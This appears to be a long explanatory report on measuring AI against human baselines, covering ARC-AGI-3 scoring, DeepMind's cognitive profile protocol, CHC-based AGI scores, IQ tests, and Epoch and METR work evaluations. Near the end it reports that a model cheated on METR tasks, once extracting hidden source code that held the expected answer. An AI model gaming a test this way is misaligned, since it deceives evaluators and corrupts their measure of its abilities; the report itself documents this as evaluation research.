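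| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students | The score of the less experienced one |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Accuracy (95.0% on mazes) |

GameWorld's figure comes from one student, so nobody can tell from it how an ordinary adult would do. The GameStore sample gives a much better idea, although people who sign up for paid online studies aren't a random sample of adults.

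Pay and motivation matter because a low human score can mean that people couldn't do the task or that they didn't bother. Tools matter too, since using a calculator changes what an arithmetic test measures. So does the number of attempts, because someone playing a puzzle game for the second time already knows the rules. ARC Prize let anyone play three preview games online in 2025, but *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that the organization decided against using those players as its baseline because it couldn't be sure that a player's first recorded game was their first.

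*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testing conditions affect how well people answer questions about pictures. It took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, cut each to two possible answers, and tested people under four conditions. People saw the picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and the question came either before the picture or after it. They answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then got the question, and 81.0% when they got the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark, the gap between conditions reached 24 points.

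Kang and colleagues also tested 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse, but just six beat the people who knew the question and could take their time. Someone could therefore truthfully report that most models are better than humans at this, or that most are worse, depending on which condition they chose.

The original human studies may have been careful, but most published reports don't give enough detail for readers to check. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this type and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it was based on. Only one paper mentioned a time limit. For one benchmark, V\*, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while people in the new study managed 60.6% at best. The published figure may still be right, because V\* asks about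 tiny details in large images, which people may be unable to make out on a fixed-size screen. The lower score may therefore be due more to the screen than to people's ability.

The problem extends beyond pictures. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from across AI evaluation. They concluded that the usual methods lack the rigor and documentation needed to support many claims of "superhuman" performance, and they offered a checklist for improving them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires similar details, including how many people took the test, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and give readers another comparison for the score.

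### Mean, median or best

Even with good data, researchers have to reduce a group of people to one number. Suppose ten people take a 20-question test and score 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 12, 14, 18 and 19. The mean is 10.6, the median is 9 and the best score is 19. A model that scores 10 is above the median, but below the mean and far below the best score.

A fourth possibility is to treat the ten people as a team and count every question that at least two of them answered correctly. The team could score 20 out of 20, although nobody in it did. This is a sensible way to check that the questions are answerable, but 20 is not a typical person's score.

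The median is usually the best average for questions about typical adults, because a few very high or low scores hardly affect it. Percentiles are better still, since they also show how far above or below the median a model ranks.

### DeepMind's protocol

The most complete plan for such a comparison is the one that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They divide cognitive ability into ten faculties, starting with eight basic ones:

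- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a first impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight.

The protocol has three steps. Researchers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data. They should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples and tools. Finally, researchers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles.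 Burnell and colleagues want an uncertainty estimate for each, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

The comparison group should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma, because real-world work draws on knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and through schooling. This raises the standard somewhat. If a fifth of adults lacked that education, and all of them would have scored in the bottom half, the median of the remaining adults would be at the 60th percentile of all adults. The actual increase would be smaller, because plenty of people who left school early would score well.

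So far this plan has few results. The paper's profiles are of three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so they have announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

### Above the median on everything

One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it is easy to read as "as capable as the median person", and very few people would score above the median on all ten.

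If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

Since real abilities tend to go together, suppose instead that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. A simple way to model this is to write a person's score on faculty $i$ as

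$$X_i = \frac{G + E_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $G$ is a general ability that contributes to all ten scores, and $E_i$ is a talent specific to faculty $i$. $G$ and the ten $E_i$ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives every $X_i$ a variance of 1. Any two scores share only $G$, so their correlation is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) = 0.5$, as required.

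The median of each score is 0, so a person is above the median on faculty $i$ when $G + E_i > 0$, which is the same as $E_i > -G$. To be above the median on all ten, the person needs all ten values of $E_i$ to be larger than $-G$. In other words, $-G$ has to be the smallest of these eleven numbers:

$$-G,\; E_1,\; E_2,\; \ldots,\; E_{10}$$

The bell curve is symmetric, so $-G$ follows the same curve as $G$. All eleven numbers are independent draws from that curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that $-G$ is the smallest is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

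The same model answers some related questions:

| | Unrelated faculties | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People above the median on all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| People above the 99th percentile on all ten | 1 in $10^{20}$ | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Percentile of a typical person's weakest faculty | 7th | 14th |

The true correlations surely vary from pair to pair, and they depend on which tasks researchers choose. But the share of people who score above the median in all ten faculties could approach one half only if the faculties were almost perfectly correlated.

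Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". If the correlations are around 0.5, that describes ten out of eleven adults, so scoring below the median somewhere is no evidence that a system is less general than a typical person. A fairer test would measure how weak the system's weakest faculty is. A system whose lowest score was at the 14th percentile would be as uneven as an ordinary adult, while a score below every person in the sample would be a real gap. The all-ten standard is still useful because a system that met it would not be worse than most people in any faculty, but it is a higher standard than being like a typical adult.

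### How ARC Prize tested people

The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 collected a large human baseline for the test, which consists of 135 small games without instructions, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other creatures' intentions. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

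ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants, though the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 486. Participants attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. They got through about nine games on average. Each person had a single attempt at each game but could restart the current level. Staff prompted people to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30.

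This resembles DeepMind's protocol in several ways. Most of the games are private, people and models start with the same information about the available actions, and ARC Prize didn't tell participants that the study involved AI. The sample is weaker, though. It included people of various ages, incomes and levels of education, and ARC Prize didn't select for puzzle-solving skill, but it didn't try to match the general population. Participants also had to be able to come to a test centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday.

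### How the score works

A completion rate alone would give full marks to a machine that tried every possible move until something worked. ARC Prize instead scores how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the human baseline for the level and $a$ is the number of actions the AI took. (The paper's version of the formula squares the cap as well, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but its text agrees with the 115% limit.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

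Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | Player's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Didn't finish | 0% |

The game's score is $(1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15$, or about 32%. This player completed four of the five levels, two of them as efficiently as the baseline, and never needed more than twice the baseline on a completed level. Without the squaring, the score would be 43%.

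ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half marks are too generous for taking twice as many actions, and a steeper penalty separates near-human play from much clumsier play. On the forum LessWrong, *momom2's shortform* objects that the rule punishes anything below human level "quadratically for no reason" and gives the hardest levels extra weight, so the score is informative mainly for systems already close to the baseline. Both points are fair. The rule does what ARC Prize wants, but a system can score 25% by completing every level with twice as many moves as a person, so that score doesn't mean it is a quarter as good.

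### Whose median?

At launch in March 2026, the baseline $h$ was the second-best result among ten first-time players, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid outliers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. But second place out of ten is still far from typical. On April 14, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

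ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. In at least one game, players could rule out the shortest solution through an early choice they couldn't have known was important, so a baseline close to the best run partly rewarded luck. The 100% cap also meant that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100% for the game. ARC Prize reported that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

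ARC Prize takes the median only over people who completed the level, so the change is smaller than the word "median" suggests. If four of ten players complete a level, the baseline is the third-best of those four, and so of all ten, whereas the old rule used the second-best. In the public game bp35, only two of 14 players finished the last level, so the baseline is the slower of those two under both rules. The baseline is close to the middle of the group only when nearly everyone finishes. In r11l, which all ten players completed, it is the sixth-best.

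Leaving the others out is practical because a player who gives up has no action count for completing the level. If ARC Prize had ranked those players last and applied the same rule to everyone, in 19 of the 25 public games it would have picked someone who didn't finish, leaving the last level without a baseline. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the chosen standard as "strong but representative human efficiency". The standard is strong, but it is representative only of people who succeed.

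The all-ten-medians problem also applies here. To score 100% on the whole test, a system must complete every level of every game about as efficiently as the median finisher. An exactly average finisher would be faster than the median on some levels and slower on others, and because of the squaring, they would lose more on the slow levels than they could gain on the fast ones. The 115% cap offsets a little of this loss.

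### "100% solvable by humans"

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two people independently completed every level on their first attempt. This doesn't mean that any one person solved all the games, or that most people solve most of them. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that failed this check, so the 100% follows from how it selected the games.

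People completed the whole game in 145 of the 342 plays (42%) listed in the published results for the 25 public games. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only to 45%. Only six of the 25 games had completion rates above 50%. ARC Prize made the private games, which it uses for official scores, considerably harder for both people and AI.

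Requiring two successes out of about ten is also a fairly weak check. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have a 26% chance of passing with ten players. ARC Prize responds that many games had far more successes than the minimum, and the public results support this, since 16 of the 25 had at least five people finish. Its broader argument, which François Chollet made when the test came out, is that if ordinary people can work out a new game without instructions or special preparation, a general intelligence should be able to as well. For that argument, two successes by untrained people are enough to show that a game needs no specialist knowledge, but they don't show that a machine that fails the game is below the typical adult.

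momom2 goes further and calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get a striking result. The accusation is too strong, because ARC Prize stated its rules openly and released the data that allow anyone to calculate the 42%. But the contrast was misleading. The 100% was the share of games that at least two people had solved, while the AI figure was an average efficiency score with a squared penalty.

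A fair comparison requires scoring people by the same rule as the machines. OpenAI did this in July 2026 using the official records of play, and estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its own model had just scored 38% on the public games. Still, the estimate is consistent with the completion rates and with momom2's earlier range of 40% to 80%, which was based on values read from ARC Prize's graphs.

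Both 42% and 48% probably understate the testers' ability somewhat. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although people had at least 20. They were guaranteed a fee of over $100 and got only $5 for each completed game, so they had little reason to persist with a hard one. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but it couldn't exclude everyone who gave up a bit early. The completion rate also ignores partial success. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished it, but ten completed at least six of its nine levels.

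In a later study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid 64 people from Prolific to play the public games while describing their thoughts aloud, and asked them to put detailed commentary ahead of speed. The data include only successful games, 144 in total, so they are useful for studying how people work out rules but can't show how many people would succeed with more encouragement.

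If the average tester scores around 48%, the models that scored below 1% in March 2026 were still far behind ordinary people, but by about 47 points rather than the 99 that the slogan implied. This correction also makes GPT-6 Astra's later result more impressive, because ARC Prize compared it with a baseline that was higher than most testers' scores.

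## How do current models score on tests made for people?

ARC-AGI-3 covers only a few abilities, and ARC Prize had to recruit hundreds of people to find out how well humans do on it. Psychologists have been writing tests of a much wider range of abilities for over a century. Many come with norms (records of how a large sample of people scored), so a researcher can turn a new score into a percentile without testing anyone else. Several groups have given such tests to language models.

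### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Later psychologists gave people large sets of tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of scores that rise and fall together. Vocabulary scores, for example, are more closely related to general knowledge than to the ability to rotate shapes mentally.

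The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these findings in three layers. *g* is at the top, above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and short-term memory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the bottom layer holds more than 80 narrow abilities, such as repeating back a list of digits. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Two people with the same overall score can therefore have quite different strengths.

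### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) uses this theory to define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the theory. The paper assigns 10 points to each of ten broad abilities, leaving out physical ones such as touch and movement. A total of 100% means AGI.

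Each ability is divided into parts, which have their own points and often their own pass marks. Speech recognition, for instance, is worth 4 of the 10 points for hearing. A model earns 2 if it transcribes clear recordings as accurately as people do, and 2 more if it manages noisy ones. The paper describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model, but two graders may reach different totals.

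Hendrycks and colleagues graded two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules; noticing when a rule changes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
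| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly inventing facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; searching a picture; some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 lost some points narrowly and others by a wide margin. Without searching the internet, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a quiz on obscure facts, to earn the points for not inventing facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). (Khoja is also one of the paper's authors.) GPT-5 came closer on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, scoring 70.8% against a pass mark of 80% and a human average of 88.9%.

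The zero for memory storage comes from tests that give the model information, such as the names of several invented people, and ask about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experience. A fixed model that starts the new session with an empty context window can't answer. There is a separate dispute about whether notes saved by a harness should count as memory.

Nobody seems to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, also relies on the 2025 scores. The 57% is therefore more than a year out of date, and newer models would probably do better. One of the points GPT-5 missed was for adapting to rules that change without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues link this ability to ARC-AGI-3, which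 GPT-6 Astra has nearly completed.

Vision is likely to remain a weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

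### Can mathematics make up for amnesia?

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a simple total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and still be severely limited by a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the definition more literally and argues that a system must match the adult across the whole profile. On that reading, GPT-5 fails whatever its average, so its 57% does not count as a partial pass.

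Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but makes weaknesses count for more. With each ability score $s_i$ written as a fraction from 0 to 1, the formula is

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\max(s_i,\varepsilon)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula doesn't work at $p = 0$, so Fourati instead uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Any score of zero is replaced by $\varepsilon$, set at one millionth, because a single zero would otherwise make the product zero.

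For GPT-5 at $p = 0$, using the scores in the table above, the calculation is

$$(0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.000001 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3)^{1/10} \approx 0.15$$

That is 15%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The final score is the average of $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp$$

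Fourati's results start from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total, which makes the other figures slightly higher too:

| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The 24% score is much less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Fourati describes $\varepsilon$ as a minimal detectable competence, but no experiment shows that GPT-5's memory storage is a millionth of an adult's rather than a hundredth. If $\varepsilon$ were 1%, the same model's result at $p = 0$ would be about 39% and its final score about 36%.

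Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18%. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are different quantities. The argument against simple averaging is much better than the 24% figure it produces. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, with everything else the same, the ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. Most people who have worked with an assistant that forgets everything overnight would say the geometric mean better reflects how much the change matters.

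### Would an ordinary adult score 100%?

Almost certainly not. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. Full marks require, among other things:

- knowledge worth the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit, in at least two sciences, two social sciences and two branches of history (a grade that roughly the best fifth of test-takers get in any one subject);
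- competition-level algebra and geometry, and multivariable calculus;
- a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test;
- recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words two days later;
- generating a short video, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish.

Hendrycks and colleagues include image and video generation because they consider turning ideas into new visual information a critical part of general intelligence today, though they concede that people usually need tools to produce complicated images. Other standards are much closer to ordinary human ability. For example, a model only has to match a typical well-educated adult at naming as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute.

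A hypothetical office manager who did well at school, never took calculus and is exactly average on Raven's matrices would lose 6 points for the exams, 5 in mathematics, 2 on the matrices, 1 for the video and perhaps 1 for the word list. If she met every other standard on the list, which is a generous assumption, she would score 85%. On these invented but fairly realistic assumptions, GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100% but only 28 points behind her.

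If AGI requires 100%, most adults would fail a test meant to capture human general intelligence, which is a good reason not to set the threshold there. GPT-5 is still not level with the office manager. It beats her by 5 points each in knowledge and mathematics, but she beats it by 9 points in memory storage and by several in vision and working memory. Many adults get by without calculus, but an adult who remembers nothing from the day before yesterday needs a carer. Researchers would have to give the whole set of tasks to a representative sample of people to find out how unusual GPT-5's profile is, because the paper gives total scores only for the two models.

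### IQ tests and adult skills

Standard intelligence tests already have such samples. Each puzzle in Raven's matrices is a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing, which the solver has to work out. Hendrycks and colleagues used two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in words. For each version, a model gets 0 points if it scores below the human median, 1 point if it reaches the median and 2 if it reaches the 90th percentile.

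GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points. Khoja and Hiscott explain that models do worse than most people when they see the puzzles as pictures, but that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, on text versions of the same puzzles. GPT-5 therefore probably earned both points on the text version, where it would have matched or beaten about 90% of people.

Older models showed an even sharper split on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used IQ tests. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google gave parts of it to models from 2024. Most scored at or above the 98th percentile of adults on verbal comprehension and the 99.5th on working memory for letters and numbers. On reasoning about pictures, the models that could take images scored at or below the 10th percentile. Models' vision has improved a great deal since, so the picture-reasoning result is a poor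 guide to a model from late 2026.

The best human sample for everyday skills comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey tests reading and arithmetic in representative samples of people aged 16 to 65, using material such as notices, charts and price lists. In 2021 the OECD asked a group of experts which of the questions AI could answer, and they estimated about 80% for literacy and two-thirds for numeracy. These estimates can't show how many adults a current model would beat, because they predate ChatGPT and are expert judgments, not test results.

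*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three psychological tests for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On Raven-type puzzles presented as text, nine people averaged 43% when choosing from eight answers and 44% when writing their own. GPT-5 scored 54% and 60.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the people at multiple choice, with 56%, but fell behind them when it had to write the answer, with 38.5%. Nine people are far too few to give a percentile, but the results show that changing the answer format can move a model from above the human average to below it.

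In the second test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for going back to boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, because they keep nothing between turns. Several still dropped almost to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no information.

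The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, requires the player to work out an unstated rule for matching cards, then notice when it changes. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did best on this test. Hendrycks and colleagues had used it to measure adaptation to new rules and had given GPT-5 no points. The two groups used different versions and scoring, which may be enough to explain the difference. Either way, a single result from a well-known test is weak evidence of a model's ability.

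### Does the same score mean the same thing?

A test made for people may not measure the same ability in a model. The simplest reason is that the questions may have been in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this by rewording questions or writing similar new ones, and kept their Raven's puzzles private.

New questions don't solve the deeper problem, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if members of both who have the same level of ability also have the same chance of each score. In symbols,

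$$P(X \mid \eta, c) = P(X \mid \eta)$$

where $X$ is the score, $\eta$ is the ability the test should measure and $c$ is the group, here people or models. Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to should tell us nothing more about how they will score. A vocabulary test in English is not invariant between native speakers and recent immigrants, for example, if we want it to measure reasoning.

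A person who can repeat twelve digits has an unusually good short-term memory, but a language model has the digits in its context window and only has to copy them. The Wechsler percentile of 99.5 for working memory therefore probably overstates what the models could do. In the game with the boxes, people found it hard to remember their moves and made almost no mistakes once they had a record of them. Models had the record and still made mistakes in using it, so the same low score would mean a poor memory in a person and something else in a model.

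Raven's puzzles offer the best evidence that these tests measure more than reasoning, because people and models find different versions harder. In Haznitrama and colleagues' small study, people found text puzzles much harder than the picture puzzles, on which an earlier group of people had averaged 81%. The models did better with text. The two sets contained different puzzles, but Khoja and Hiscott report the same advantage for models when the text describes identical puzzles. They also mention an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse.

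Scores on different tests also correlate differently in models than in people. Krakauer analysed 19 models with results on five popular benchmarks and found that one general factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than *g* explains in people. This may mostly reflect newer models being better at everything, rather than general intelligence, and human test-takers have no equivalent series of improved versions. The models also learned from much of the same internet text, and their developers work to improve scores on known benchmarks. Among models released since late 2024, the general factor explained only 64% of the variation on a set of four benchmarks, though just four models had complete results.

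A near-perfect score can mean less for a model than for a person, because a person who can count the mugs in one picture can count them in the next. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of their simple questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when success meant being right every time across repeated tries and closely related questions. That is roughly what we would expect if the models can do the tasks but occasionally make random mistakes, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed about 89% of the time.

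A model that solves more matrix puzzles than 90% of people is better than they are at those puzzles, however it solves them. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) therefore goes too far in asking whether applying CHC theory to AI is a category error. But the percentile is unreliable for predicting the model's other abilities, even one as basic as reading a clock, which Hendrycks and colleagues test separately.

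## Where do current systems still fail at work that people do?

An employer can't tell from a model's score on a matrix test whether the model can do a job, so several groups have given models real work. Nearly all compared the models with trained professionals, so a model that fails one of these work tests may still do better than most adults would.

### A research group tries to automate itself

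Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the output against a checklist based on the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the October 2026 round, both at 65%.

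Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it, so the 65% doesn't measure how close the models are to replacing the staff. The checklist items they met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

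This comparison is with specialists Epoch hired for the work. Most adults couldn't plan a machine-learning experiment at all, so a model at 65% isn't necessarily behind them. Epoch also removes tasks from the list once models can do them, so the list will always show AI failing. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

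### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself take five minutes or all day on a task that takes a person two hours.

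*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

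The standard horizon is for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. Horizons at 80% are much shorter. A simple curve relates the two:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when $(t/h)^k = 1/4$, so the 50% and 80% horizons together determine $k$ and the rest of the curve.

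METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 12 hours and 70 minutes for a more recent model. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5 (2025) | The model with a 12-hour horizon |
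|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 56% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 33% |

The newer model's 50% horizon is five times as long, but on this calculation it is no more reliable at one-minute tasks. Its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so it completes some very long tasks and still fails some short ones. Task length therefore predicts its failures less well. People's failures are easier to predict from task length, since a bookkeeper who can reconcile a year of accounts will almost never fail to reconcile a day.

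The 50% figure could also mean either that a model always completes half the tasks and never the other half, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. In the first case, an employer could learn which tasks to hand over. In the second, it would help to run the model several times, provided someone could recognise a good result.

The curve is only an approximation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

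The longest horizons are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR, like ARC Prize, averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

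Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

All these horizons are measured against skilled people. Someone who has never programmed would fail most of the software tasks no matter how much time they had, so even GPT-5 was far ahead of a typical adult on them.

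### Work without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use. The staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

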